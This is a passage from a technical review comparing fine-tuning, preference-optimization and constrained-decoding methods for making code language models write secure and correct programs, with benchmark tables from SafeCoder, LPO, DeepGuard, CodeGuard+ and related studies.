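Newer studies have tested other adapters, which are small trained additions to a frozen model. *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven adapters on eight models with 1 to 16 billion parameters. Prefix tuning supplies learned vectors to every layer, while prompt tuning adds them only to the input. LoRA adds the product of two small trained matrices to each large weight matrix it adapts.

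The training data was quite different from SVEN's: 140,668 Python programs that three static analyzers had passed, with no vulnerable versions for contrast. Except for SVEN, the methods used the ordinary language modeling loss on whole programs. Lee and colleagues then tested security on 81 prompts at six temperatures, a setting that controls how random the model's sampling is. They counted a program as a success if it compiled and the analyzers found no vulnerability. The results for CodeGen2 16B, their best model on this measure, were:

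| Method | Compiles | Secure, among those that compile | Compiles and is secure | HumanEval pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.8% | 77.5% | 67.3% | 19.9% |
| LoRA | 95.9% | 77.7% | 74.5% | 20.0% |
| SVEN | 91.2% | 79.5% | 72.4% | 20.3% |
| Prefix tuning | 94.9% | 83.5% | 79.2% | 20.4% |
| Prompt tuning | 95.5% | 84.7% | 80.9% | 20.7% |

Prompt tuning had the best overall rate on seven of the eight models, and HumanEval pass@1 rose slightly on all eight. But about half of its 13.6-point gain on CodeGen2 16B came from programs compiling more often, as did nearly all of LoRA's gain. SVEN's HumanEval score also rose, unlike in the original trial, but its loss functions were designed for pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs, so this is not a close replication.

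The security gain also depended on temperature. At temperature 1.0, prompt tuning raised the share of programs that compiled and were secure by an average of 15 points across the eight models. At 0.2, the temperature Lee and colleagues used for pass@1, the average gain was only about 3 points. At 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, prompt tuning lowered the share for six of the eight models. The study measured correctness at a setting where prompt tuning did little for security. He and Vechev had found the opposite pattern, with SVEN most secure at low temperatures, and neither study explains the disagreement. Lee and colleagues' figures are inconsistent with each other. For CodeGen2 16B, the six temperature results average 62.3% for the base model and 71.4% with prompt tuning, well below the overall rates in the table.

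Lee and colleagues did manually review 200 of the programs generated from the security prompts at temperature 1.0, and judged that 94.5% kept their intended function. This is some evidence of correctness on the security tasks themselves, though a reader's judgement is a looser standard than unit tests.

The gains came mostly from a few vulnerability classes. Prompt and prefix tuning cut SQL and command injection by about 92% but barely helped with path traversal or hard-coded passwords. On Java, prompt tuning improved CodeLlama's overall rate only from 51.9% to 56.6%.

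Chae, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Insecure Coding Habits Die Hard*, got mixed results in C. They repaired vulnerable programs automatically, trained four models on 33,975 of the repaired programs, and tested the models on 68 prompts. Prefix tuning raised the number of programs that compiled without a CodeQL warning from 19 to 43 for StarCoder2-7B, but lowered it from 22 to 21 for CodeGen-16B. Prompt tuning worked better than prefix tuning on both CodeGen models but worse on StarCoder2-7B. Chae and colleagues say they did not verify functional correctness, so these counts could include programs that do the wrong thing.

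*DeepGuard* uses a three-part objective similar to SVEN's, covering security, fluency and functional correctness, but trains a LoRA adapter on pairs of vulnerable and secure programs.

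## Fine-tuning on pairs of secure and insecure programs

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, either directly or through a LoRA adapter, whereas SVEN trains only a prefix and leaves the weights fixed. The best-known such fine-tuning method is SafeCoder, which He and colleagues proposed in 2024 as SVEN's successor. It builds security into instruction tuning, the stage at which a model that has only learned to continue text learns to carry out requests.

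### SafeCoder's training data

Each SafeCoder training example contains an instruction and two programs that carry it out, one secure and one vulnerable. To cover more than SVEN's nine CWEs without inspecting every example by hand, He et al. automated the search for security fixes.

The researchers started with over 145 million GitHub commits. A simple filter kept commits whose messages contained keywords for a particular CWE and that changed at most 40 lines in two files, because larger commits usually add features or reorganize code. About 150,000 commits remained. CodeQL then analyzed each project before and after the commit, and a commit counted as a fix only if CodeQL found a given weakness before it and none after it. Many projects depended on libraries that the researchers could not resolve, so CodeQL could analyze only about 25,000 of them, and it confirmed 1,211 fixes. After trimming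 two overrepresented CWEs and cleaning the data, the researchers had 465 pairs covering 23 CWEs and six languages. For each pair, GPT-4 wrote an instruction of at most two sentences that did not mention security.

Adding SVEN's 803 pairs brought the dataset to 1,268, but some classes still had few examples. The new data had 76 examples of cross-site scripting and only one of incorrect file permissions (CWE-732). SafeCoder therefore repeats the examples for each rare combination of CWE and language until there are at least 20, or 40 for general-purpose models.

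Checking the training code automatically with CodeQL has a drawback, because the finished models were also evaluated with CodeQL. A model trained this way may partly learn to write code that passes CodeQL's checks, and such code is not always secure.

### Two losses on the tokens that differ

One of the pairs comes from a commit that fixed inadequate encryption strength (CWE-326). Both programs create a key for RSA, a common form of encryption, and they differ in a single number:

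```python
key = RSA.generate(bits=1024)   # vulnerable: the key is too short
key = RSA.generate(bits=2048)   # secure
```

Like SVEN, SafeCoder marks the security-critical tokens with a mask mₜ, which it sets by comparing the two programs token by token. In the full dataset, code changes cover about 9% of the tokens. For an instruction i, a secure program s and a vulnerable program v, the losses are:

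L_sec = − Σₜ mₜ · log P(sₜ | s_<t, i)

L_vul = − Σₜ mₜ · log(1 − P(vₜ | v_<t, i))

L_sec works like SVEN's language modeling term. L_vul is an unlikelihood loss, which grows as the model gives more probability to the marked tokens of the vulnerable program.

Suppose each number is one token and the model initially gives 1024 a probability of 0.7 and 2048 a probability of 0.25. L_sec is then 1.39 and L_vul is 1.20. If training lowers the probability of 1024 to 0.05 and raises that of 2048 to 0.9, L_sec falls to 0.11 and L_vul to 0.05. The unlikelihood loss, L_vul, would not be enough alone, because the model could reduce it by assigning more probability to 512, an even weaker key. SVEN's contrastive loss also pushes the model away from vulnerable tokens, but it needs a second, insecure model for comparison.

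Unlike SVEN, SafeCoder does not mark whole lines in vulnerable programs, so the unlikelihood loss may have nothing to penalize when a repair only inserts code.

He and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see how much each contributed to the secure rate:

| Version | StarCoder-1B | Phi-2-2.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full SafeCoder | 92.1% | 90.9% |
| Without the unlikelihood loss | 87.0% | 79.0% |
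| Without the masks | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Without the 465 new pairs | 74.1% | 69.2% |

The new data mattered most. Without the masks, both losses apply to every token, so training rewards shared code in the secure program and penalizes the same code in the insecure one.

Simpler fine-tuning on security fixes has produced much smaller gains than SafeCoder. Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploratory Study on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Secure Code Generation*, trained two models on 4,900 vulnerability-fixing commits in C and C++, without pairing the fixes with the vulnerable versions. The secure rate rose by at most about six percentage points in C and five in C++. CodeGen2's rate, for example, rose from 56% to 62.4%. The models and test tasks differ from SafeCoder's, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of SafeCoder's losses.

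### The basis for "security-for-free"

SafeCoder drops SVEN's KL term, which competed with the security terms, and uses ordinary instruction data to preserve functional correctness. Training samples at random from a pool of security pairs and ordinary examples. The loss is L_sec + L_vul for a security pair and the usual loss on the whole answer for an ordinary example. The ordinary data was 33,000 programming examples for code models and 18,000 chatbot conversations for general models.

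He et al. tested six models on 60 short scenarios, 18 of them from the SVEN trial. They generated 100 programs per scenario, discarded those that did not parse or compile, and used CodeQL to check the rest for the targeted weakness. They measured correctness separately on HumanEval. Below, "ordinary tuning" means tuning on the same instruction data without the security pairs.

| Model | Secure rate, untuned | Secure rate, ordinary tuning | Secure rate, SafeCoder | HumanEval pass@1, ordinary tuning | HumanEval pass@1, SafeCoder |
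|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 55.6% | 62.9% | 92.1% | 20.4% | 19.4% |
| StarCoder-3B | 60.3% | 68.3% | 93.0% | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.0% | 66.6% | 91.2% | 36.8% | 35.9% |
| Phi-2-2.7B | 67.1% | 69.9% | 90.9% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| Llama2-7B | 55.8% | 59.2% | 89.2% | 13.3% | 11.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 55.5% | 63.1% | 89.6% | 35.2% | 33.7% |

The secure rate rose from about 60% to about 90%. Ordinary tuning accounts for some of the rise, and SafeCoder accounts for an average of 26 points. At the time, adding a security reminder to the prompts of four other instruction-tuned models raised their secure rates by only 2 to 5 points.

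The paper describes this as "security-for-free" because correctness stayed close to that of the ordinarily tuned models. HumanEval pass@1 was 0.9 to 2.7 points lower for all six models. On MBPP, a second set of basic Python problems, it fell for one model, stayed level for two and rose for three.

Some scenarios also fell far below the 90% average. In He et al.'s breakdown of the StarCoder-1B results, most scenarios reached 100%. But when the task was to generate an RSA key in Go, the secure rate fell from 54% with ordinary tuning to 24% with SafeCoder, although the equivalent Python scenario reached 100%. The rate fell from 97% to 3% for hashing a password in Python, and from 81% to 5% for a Go database query. The training data included only eight SQL injection fixes in Go.

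Like SVEN's evaluation, SafeCoder's did not run unit tests on the programs it checked with CodeQL. The claim that security improved without a loss of functional correctness therefore rests on tasks where security hardly matters. Later re-tests that scored both properties on the same programs were much less favorable.

### Localized preference optimization

Preference training shows a model two answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Standard versions compare whole answers, which suits summaries better than programs that differ in a few tokens. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (Saqib, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) introduced localized preference optimization (LPO), which restricts the comparison to the tokens that differ.

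The training pairs came from GPT-4o rather than a search of GitHub. The prompts combined 534 security issues, taken from MITRE's catalogue and analyzer documentation, with 75 Python libraries prone to misuse. For each prompt, GPT-4o produced a task, an insecure program, a secure one and an explanation of both. Analyzers found problems in 37.4% of the supposedly secure programs. One round of repair cut this to 12.7% and three rounds cut it to 9.4%, but the extra rounds made the code needlessly complicated, and models trained on it performed worse. The final dataset has 9,987 Python examples covering 431 CWEs.

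Training has two stages. The model first learns to write the security explanation followed by the secure program. The preference stage then compares the secure program y⁺ with the insecure one y⁻, using masks m⁺ and m⁻ like SafeCoder's:

Δ = (β / |y⁺|) · Σₜ m⁺ₜ · log P(y⁺ₜ) − (β / |y⁻|) · Σₜ m⁻ₜ · log P(y⁻ₜ)

L_LPO = − log σ(Δ − γ) − α · Σₜ (1 − m⁺ₜ) · log P(y⁺ₜ)

Each probability depends on the prompt, the explanation and the earlier tokens. |y| is the program's length, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term of the loss shrinks as Δ, the model's preference for the secure tokens, rises above a target margin γ. The second term, meant to protect correctness, is the ordinary language modeling loss on all the other tokens, including the explanation. Saqib and colleagues set β to 10, γ to 5.4 and α to 0.05.

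With these values, the preference term keeps affecting training long after the model clearly favors the secure program. If the RSA programs were 100 tokens long and the model gave 2048 a probability of 0.9 and 1024 a probability of 0.05, Δ would be only about 0.29. To reach the margin of 5.4, the model would have to give 1024 a probability below one in 10²³. Pairs that differ in more tokens reach the margin sooner. SafeCoder's unlikelihood loss, by contrast, is almost flat once the vulnerable token has a low probability. The preference term's continued effect may help explain why LPO depends so much on its second term.

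The results for StarCoder2-7B show that dependence. Security here is the share of parsable programs on the SecurityEval tasks in which neither CodeQL nor Bandit found an issue. Correctness is pass@1 on the Python part of HumanEval-X, a multilingual version of HumanEval.

| Version | Secure rate | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 43.7% | 33.2% |
| First stage only | 68.4% | 38.2% |
| Whole-program preference training | 68.0% | 38.3% |
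| LPO | 88.6% | 38.9% |
| LPO without the loss on other tokens | 92.0% | 27.4% |
| LPO without the written explanation | 87.8% | 18.8% |

Comparing whole programs added nothing to the first stage, while comparing only the differing tokens added 20 points. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) also reports no benefit from standard preference training, with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B reaching a security rate of 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 88.3% after subsequent preference training.

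Removing the loss on the other tokens raised the secure rate further but lowered pass@1 by 11.5 points. Saqib and colleagues explain that the model then tends to write incoherent code that an analyzer does not flag.

They also say that LPO improves general programming, since all four trained models scored higher than their base models. But the first stage alone brought most of that improvement, and the preference stage often reversed part of it. On MBXP, a second programming benchmark, the preference stage lowered pass@1 for all four models, by 0.3 to 3.5 points. Mistral-7B also fell from 37.1% to 28.7% on HumanEval-X.

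Security and correctness were again measured on different tasks. StarCoder2-7B with LPO had security issues in 11.4% of its programs, compared with 46.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it solved only 38.9% of the HumanEval-X problems, compared with Claude's 92.3%. These figures cannot show which model would produce more programs that are both correct and secure.

Related work has varied both the data and the training signal. *ProSec* synthesizes coding scenarios that expose a particular model's vulnerabilities. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses token-level rewards in reinforcement learning.

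### Secure-Instruct and gains on the same programs

Two later fine-tuning methods have joint results. Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2025), in *Secure-Instruct*, used CWEval, and *DeepGuard* used scenarios from CodeGuard+.

| Method | How security was measured | How correctness was measured | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCoder | CodeQL, 60 scenarios | HumanEval, MBPP | no |
| LPO | CodeQL and Bandit, four task sets | HumanEval-X, MBXP | no |
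| Secure-Instruct | security tests, 119 CWEval tasks | functional tests on the same programs | yes |
| DeepGuard | CodeQL, 18 CodeGuard+ scenarios | unit tests on the same programs | yes |

Secure-Instruct synthesizes training data from MITRE's descriptions of 44 CWEs in two ways. In the first, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 1,560 programs that were meant to be vulnerable. CodeQL and SonarQube confirmed that 475 were vulnerable, and the models then tried to repair each one five times, which produced 856 verified pairs. Li and colleagues trained on these pairs with SafeCoder's losses, along with ordinary programming examples. In the second, the models wrote secure programs directly, and 15,600 of them passed both analyzers. Li and colleagues used these for ordinary instruction tuning, without any vulnerable programs.

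The second approach did slightly better overall. Its results are below. The secure rates come from CWEBench, a set of 93 scenarios that Li and colleagues assembled and checked with CodeQL.

| Model | CWEBench secure rate | CWEval pass@1 | CWEval joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 47.6% → 69.8% | 22.1% → 34.9% | 8.9% → 22.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.5% → 66.4% | 30.1% → 31.3% | 12.5% → 18.3% |
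| CodeGen2-7B | 48.8% → 57.0% | 20.7% → 20.9% | 7.4% → 7.5% |
| StarCoder-1B | 55.4% → 67.5% | 15.3% → 12.7% | 6.1% → 7.4% |

The paper's abstract reports a 157.3% relative joint improvement for CodeLlama, a rise of 14 percentage points. About half of this gain came from writing more programs that worked, as pass@1 rose by a factor of 1.58. The secure share of working programs rose from 40% to 66%, a factor of 1.63. The untuned models had not been instruction-tuned, so part of the gain may also come from learning to follow requests.

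Secure rates on CWEBench rose by 8 points for CodeGen2 and 12 points for StarCoder-1B, but joint rates on CWEval barely changed. The benchmarks contain different tasks, so a higher secure rate on one does not necessarily carry over to the other.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the vulnerable programs are needed. When they cut the secure-only dataset to 865 examples, about the size of the paired one, the two datasets gave nearly equal secure rates on CWEBench. The rate with pairs was 2.5 points higher on CodeLlama and 2.8 points lower on StarCoder-1B, with smaller differences on the other two models. In SafeCoder's ablation, removing the penalty on vulnerable tokens lowered the secure rate by 5 to 12 points. That ablation is the cleaner test of the loss itself, because Secure-Instruct's two versions also differed in their programs and ordinary data, but it has no joint scores.

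### DeepGuard

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and the last layer's output determines the next-token probabilities. SVEN and SafeCoder compute their losses from those probabilities. DeepGuard also uses the outputs of earlier layers, on the theory that they contain information about vulnerabilities that fades by the final layers.

To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each layer to recognize vulnerable code. On Seed-Coder-8B, classifier confidence peaked at 0.9995 in layer 9 of 32 and fell to 0.857 in the last layer. Three of the four other models also showed a drop. In all four models with a drop, confidence peaked below the top four layers, which are the only layers the method reads.

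DeepGuard combines the four layers' states for each token by a weighted average, with learned weights that vary from token to token. A small network, the analyzer, converts the result into a security score between 0 and 1. Training uses SVEN's 803 pairs and three loss terms:

L = L_gen + 0.5 · L_sec + 1.0 · L_kl

L_gen is the language modeling loss on secure programs. L_sec pushes the analyzer's average score for the secure program above its score for the vulnerable one by a set margin. L_kl is a KL stability term like SVEN's.

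DeepGuard also adjusts the model's output during generation. In training, it keeps a table with one entry per token in the vocabulary, raising the entry when the token appears in a secure program and lowering it when the token appears in a vulnerable one. Before the model writes code, the analyzer rates the prompt's risk once. DeepGuard then adds the table to the model's raw next-token scores at every step, scaled so that riskier prompts get a stronger adjustment. An entry can change a raw score by at most 1, so it multiplies a token's relative odds by at most e, or about 2.7. In one command injection example, this made the model less likely to write `f`, which in Python can begin a string with user input inserted in it.

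The tests covered the nine CWEs in the training data:

| Model | pass@1, base | pass@1, DeepGuard | Joint rate, base | Joint rate, security reminder | Joint rate, DeepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 91.0% | 86.7% | 69.6% | 62.3% | 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 80.9% | 83.2% | 61.9% | 70.2% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 81.7% | 81.1% | 57.0% | 58.5% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 91.4% | 88.5% | 68.8% | 64.6% | 70.4% |
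| Seed-Coder-8B | 84.9% | 86.6% | 61.8% | 74.5% | 80.7% |

The joint rate rose for every model, by between 1.6 and 19 points, but on Seed-Coder-8B a reminder alone produced two-thirds of the gain. The paper's headline improvement of 11.9% over SVEN is again relative, and averages 7.8 points. Constrained decoding, which leaves the weights unchanged, had higher joint rates than DeepGuard on both DeepSeek models.

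### A higher secure share and fewer useful programs

The researchers also removed parts of DeepGuard on Seed-Coder-8B:

| Version | pass@1 | Secure share of working programs | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 84.9% | 72.8% | 61.8% |
| Full DeepGuard | 86.6% | 93.2% | 80.7% |
| Without the stability term | 74.1% | 98.5% | 73.0% |
| Reading only the last layer | 82.7% | 89.3% | 73.8% |
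| Without the token table | 84.8% | 72.5% | 61.5% |

Without the stability term, nearly every working program is secure, but far fewer programs work. The joint rate is the product of the two:

- with the stability term, 0.8659 × 0.9321 = 0.8071
- without it, 0.7412 × 0.9849 = 0.7300

Per 100 attempts, removing the term cuts the number of working but vulnerable programs from about six to one, but raises the number of broken programs from 13 to 26. The number that are both correct and secure falls by almost eight. Perfect security could not have made up for this, because the share of programs that are both correct and secure cannot exceed pass@1, which was 74.1% without the term.

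The last row of the table is more surprising because, with the token table switched off, the fine-tuned model scored almost exactly the same as the base model on all three measures. On Seed-Coder-8B, the changes to the weights alone did not make the code more secure. The gain depended on adjusting the token scores during generation, although that step uses the analyzer and the token table that training produced.

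The adjustment also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. It lowered HumanEval pass@1 from 79.6% to 72.1% on Seed-Coder-8B, from 62.4% to 56.0% on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and from 29.4% to 24.5% on DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B had scored 34.8% before fine-tuning, so the full method reduced its correct answers by almost a third, while its pass@1 on the security scenarios barely changed. *DeepGuard* suggests switching the adjustment off when general correctness matters more. On Seed-Coder-8B that would also remove the security gain, so a developer would have to know in advance which requests carry a security risk.

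## Constrained decoding, scored for security and correctness on the same programs

Constrained decoding restricts what a model may write without changing its weights. Fu and colleagues proposed it for secure code in 2024, in the same paper that showed SVEN's loss of correctness. Their method, which later papers call CodeGuard+ after the benchmark, needs no training data, but someone has to list phrases that a secure program must or must not contain.

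### How a decoder picks tokens

Earlier studies of code security mostly used nucleus sampling. At each step, it keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, often 0.95, rescales them and draws one at random. Suppose that in the function that unsubscribes a user, the model gives the quotation mark a probability of 0.70 and the question mark 0.26. Together they exceed 0.95, so the decoder drops all other tokens and picks the secure question mark about 27% of the time. If the quotation mark had a probability of 0.96, it alone would pass the threshold, and nucleus sampling would never write the secure version.

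Beam search follows several partial programs, called beams, at once. It repeatedly extends each beam by one token and keeps the B most probable results. At the end it returns the most probable complete program, so the same prompt always gives the same answer. Fu and colleagues found that this answer was often wrong or vulnerable. They added randomness with a method they call beam sampling, which draws the B beams according to their probabilities.

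The choice of decoder matters even without any security measure. Switching CodeGen-2.7B from nucleus to beam sampling raised pass@1 from 49.9% to 61.4% and the joint rate from 26.1% to 33.8%. SVEN's prefix raised the joint rate by only 3.1 points under nucleus sampling. If the decoder varies in a comparison of steering methods, readers could easily mistake its effect for that of the steering method.

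### Required and forbidden phrases

The constrained problem is to generate a program y from the model's distribution so that y satisfies every constraint in a given set:

y = Gen(P(y | x)), subject to y ⊨ φ₁, …, y ⊨ φ_C

Gen is the decoding procedure, and y ⊨ φ means that y satisfies φ. With beam search, the decoder looks for the program with the highest P(y | x) among those that meet the constraints. With sampling, it draws one of them at random.

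Each constraint is a phrase that the generated code must or must not contain. The phrase can be fixed, such as a function name, or a template, such as `if ({i} >= 0 && {i} < {size})`, whose blanks take variable names from the prompt. Fu and colleagues wrote constraints for all 91 tasks in their benchmark. The constraints require a safer library function for 42 tasks, input validation for 19, and the separation of untrusted data from commands for 12. None of the constraints concerns functional correctness.

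### One task, step by step

One of the tasks is to write a C program that turns floating-point numbers into text and prints them. The danger is an out-of-bounds write (CWE-787). Reduced to its core, the choice looks like this:

```c
char buf[16];
sprintf(buf, "%f", x);                // forbidden: no limit on length
snprintf(buf, sizeof buf, "%f", x);   // required: writes at most 16 bytes
```

If x is 10³⁰, the text is 38 characters long, and `sprintf` writes past the end of the buffer. The constraints for this task require the phrase `snprintf` and forbid `sprintf`.

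The first of the two techniques, Constrained Beam Sampling, enforces them as follows:

1. The decoder starts from the current beams (25 in the trial) and samples continuations from the model's probabilities, avoiding tokens that might lead to a forbidden phrase.
2. It also makes extra candidates by appending the next token of a required phrase, however improbable the model finds it.
3. It groups all candidates by how much of the required phrases they already contain, and takes the most probable ones from each group as the new beams.

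Suppose the model splits `snprintf` into `sn` + `printf` and `sprintf` into `s` + `printf`. The decoder blocks `printf` after `s`. It also appends `sn` to a beam, even if the model gives that token a probability of only 0.05. This beam would probably lose to the others in a plain ranking, but the grouping protects it, and the next step can add `printf` to complete the phrase. The decoder may also force the phrase into places where it makes no sense. The model gives those beams low probabilities, so they tend to lose to beams in the same group where the phrase fits better.

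After that, the model writes the arguments on its own. The constraint covers the function's name but not the size passed to it, so `snprintf(buf, 1000, "%f", x)` would satisfy both phrases and still overflow the buffer.

### Revising the whole program at once

A decoder that works from left to right cannot tell whether a half-written program that has not yet validated its input will do so later. The second technique avoids this by adapting MuCoLa, an existing method for constrained text, which revises all the tokens together. It represents each token by its embedding, the vector the model uses for that token, and assigns the whole program an energy:

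E(y) = −log P(y | x) + Σᵢ λᵢ (fᵢ(y) − εᵢ) + Σⱼ λⱼ (εⱼ − fⱼ(y))

The index i runs over required phrases and j over forbidden ones. Each f is small when its phrase appears in the program, and ε is the threshold below which the phrase counts as present. The energy rises when a required phrase is missing or a forbidden phrase appears. In each round, the method moves the embeddings in the direction that lowers the energy, adds some random noise, and replaces each embedding with that of the nearest real token. The weight λ of an unmet constraint grows over the rounds, up to 500.

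The method requires a model that uses the same embeddings for input and output, so Fu and colleagues could test it only on StarCoder2-3B. Of the working programs it produced, 66.7% were secure, the highest share in the trial. But its pass@1 was 46.1%, compared with 77.6% for unconstrained beam sampling, and the joint rate fell from 46.1% to 39.6%. The researchers explain that code constraints contain more tokens than the single keywords common in text generation, and that the method confuses `[` with `(`. The position of a phrase also matters more in code, because a null check protects a pointer only if it comes before the pointer's first use.

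### The 2024 results

The trial used the benchmark's two analyzers and its unit tests to score GPT-4 and seven open models, including SVEN. The constrained decoding results below are for Constrained Beam Sampling.

| Model | pass@1, beam sampling | pass@1, constrained | Joint rate, nucleus | Joint rate, beam sampling | Joint rate, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2.7B | 61.4% | 61.1% | 26.1% | 33.8% | 51.3% |
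| SVEN (CodeGen-2.7B with prefix) | 55.2% | 54.2% | 29.1% | 36.3% | 46.3% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 77.6% | 70.8% | 38.9% | 46.1% | 59.6% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 78.4% | 76.2% | 43.6% | 50.5% | 59.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 82.2% | 72.2% | 46.5% | 49.9% | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 80.7% | 71.9% | 46.5% | 46.6% | 58.0% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 81.7% | 69.8% | 44.5% | 49.0% | 60.9% |

Constrained decoding raised the share of programs that were both secure and correct for every model, by 8.6 to 17.5 points over beam sampling. With constraints, every model except SVEN also scored higher on this measure than GPT-4, which reached 47.5% with nucleus sampling. Correctness fell, by almost 12 points on CodeLlama-34B, but most of the lost programs had worked and been vulnerable. CodeLlama's count of such programs dropped from about 33 to 9 per 100 attempts.

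SVEN's advantage over the base model was smaller when security and correctness were scored on the same programs. Under nucleus sampling, its secure rate was 18.3 points higher than the base model's, but its pass@1 was 6.9 points lower, so its joint rate (the share of programs that were both secure and correct) was only 3.1 points higher. The base model with constrained decoding had a joint rate 15 points above that of SVEN with beam sampling. Adding constraints to SVEN also helped, but less than adding them to the base model, perhaps because SVEN's prefix had already reduced correctness somewhat.

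However, the comparison favored constrained decoding, because the constraints often specified the fix, while SVEN received no information about the weakness in each task. Constrained CodeGen had a joint rate of 44.3% and SVEN 27.9% on 58 tasks from vulnerability classes that were absent from SVEN's training data but known to the people who wrote the constraints.

The constrained decoder also got more attempts. Its output doesn't always meet the constraints, so Fu and colleagues generated up to 100 programs per task to collect ten that did. A fairer baseline would generate as many programs with ordinary decoding and select among them. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) made this kind of comparison for 66 techniques meant to improve generated code, using the model Gemma 4 31B. Only one technique clearly beat picking the best of several ordinary drafts with the same amount of compute.

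### Writing the constraint before the vulnerability is known

Fu and colleagues say that the knowledge from an undergraduate security course is enough to write the constraints. This seems plausible for their benchmark, where each task comes with a known CWE. But a developer with a new request first has to guess which weakness the generated code is likely to have, and then what form it will take.

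Even when the weakness is known, several of the published constraints do not fully rule it out. The examples in the last column of this table are invented and do not come from the trial.

| Task | Constraint in the trial | How a program could comply and stay vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Copy memory to another buffer | require `memcpy` | copy more bytes than the destination holds |
| Unpack a tar archive | require `os.path.isfile`, forbid `extractall` | check that a file exists, but not where it will be written |
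| Delete an email address from a database | forbid joining the variable to text with `+`, `%` or `format` | insert the address with an f-string, which the list omits |
| Allocate memory and set a field | require `if (p == NULL)` | check the pointer after using it |

For the memory task, Fu and colleagues describe the aim as using `memcpy` "in a safe way", but their constraint can only require the function's name to appear. The constraint for a use-after-free task is too strict because it forbids the word `buffer` altogether, which suits few prompts except those where the freed variable has that name.

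In the trial, meeting the constraints did not always make a program secure. For the six models other than SVEN, subtracting the joint rate from pass@1 leaves 9 to 17 programs per 100 that met the constraints and passed the unit tests but that an analyzer still flagged. The true number could be lower or higher because analyzers make errors.

Dai and colleagues give an example of such an error. With constrained decoding, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote a function that runs a backup script and logs the result. The function checks that the script exists, but doesn't check it for malicious commands before running it. CodeQL found no problem, but Dai and colleagues count it as command injection. Their verdict is debatable because the task was to run a script that the caller supplies, but no list of phrases could determine who is allowed to supply it. Constrained decoding also produced the program mentioned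 earlier that contained only imports and a function header.

*SoK* (2026), a review of secure code generation, says decoding constraints provide "a hard guarantee without retraining", but only for weaknesses that someone can express in tokens. The guarantee covers the phrases in a program, not its security, and Fu and colleagues achieved even that by discarding programs that did not comply. Missing checks are especially hard to express. *SPLASH* (2026) lists absent input validation, an omitted salt and a missing authorization guard as flaws that often leave no pattern for an analyzer's rule to match. A constraint can require the phrase for such a check, but only if the person writing the constraint already knows that the program needs it.

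A later test suggests that the gains depend on the benchmark. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), constrained decoding raised the joint rates of two newer models by about 9.5 points on the CodeGuard+ tasks but only about 2.3 points on CWEval. The benchmarks also differ in their languages and security checks, so poorly fitting phrases don't explain the whole difference.

### Access to the model

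Constrained Beam Sampling needs the probability of every possible next token and the ability to override the model's choice at each step. MuCoLa needs more access, including to the embeddings and the gradients of the energy with respect to them. Commercial model APIs usually return only text, or at most the probabilities of a few top tokens. For this reason, Dai and colleagues left GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o out of their constrained decoding tests, and Fu and colleagues ran GPT-4 only without constraints.

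A customer of a closed model could still reject finished programs that lack a required phrase, but would pay for every rejected one. The customer could also put advice such as "use snprintf" in the prompt. Dai and colleagues report that CodeGuard+ adds such text to the request, so some of its effect in their tests may have come from the added text and not the decoder.

### Replacing the phrases with a learned signal

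Most later decoding methods dispense with hand-written phrases. CoSec (2024) and its successor CoSec+ (2025) run a small security-trained model alongside the base model, an approach called co-decoding. At each step, the security model proposes a token. The decoder accepts it if

min(1, B / S) > a

where B and S are the probabilities that the base model and the security model give the token, and a is usually 0.3. Otherwise it draws a token from the base model.

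Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoGATE* that this rule is backwards in one respect, because it accepts a proposed token more easily when the security model has little basis for it, as may happen with an unfamiliar kind of code. Suppose the base model gives the token a probability of 0.2. If the security model gives it 0.9, the ratio is 0.22 and the decoder rejects it. If the security model gives it only 0.1, the ratio is 2 and the decoder accepts it.

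CoGATE adds a gate that ignores the security model whenever its predictions are too spread out. One version measures the spread by the probability of the top token, and another by the entropy of the whole distribution. On CWEval, the entropy version raised the joint rate of all six models tested by 2.1 to 6.2 points over the base model, while CoSec+ raised it by 0.7 to 2.8 points. The largest gain was on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, from 13.6% to 19.8%, so about 80% of attempts were still broken or vulnerable. Hu and colleagues set the gate's threshold using CWEval scores on a development split, which may favor the gate on this benchmark.

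SCoDE, another recent method, trains a matrix that shifts the model's output toward secure code, and applies it by contrasting token scores during generation. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* compared it with CoSec and DeepGuard on CodeGuard+ tasks. These are some of the joint rates:

| Model | Base | CoSec | SCoDE | DeepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 66.5% | 63.5% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
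| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 60.0% | 62.2% | 70.1% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 57.6% | 59.8% | 64.2% | 69.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 66.1% | 61.4% | 61.9% | 68.7% |

Two of the four models did worse with CoSec than with no steering, and one did worse with SCoDE. In *DeepGuard*'s tests, hand-written constraints had a higher joint rate than CoSec on all five models.

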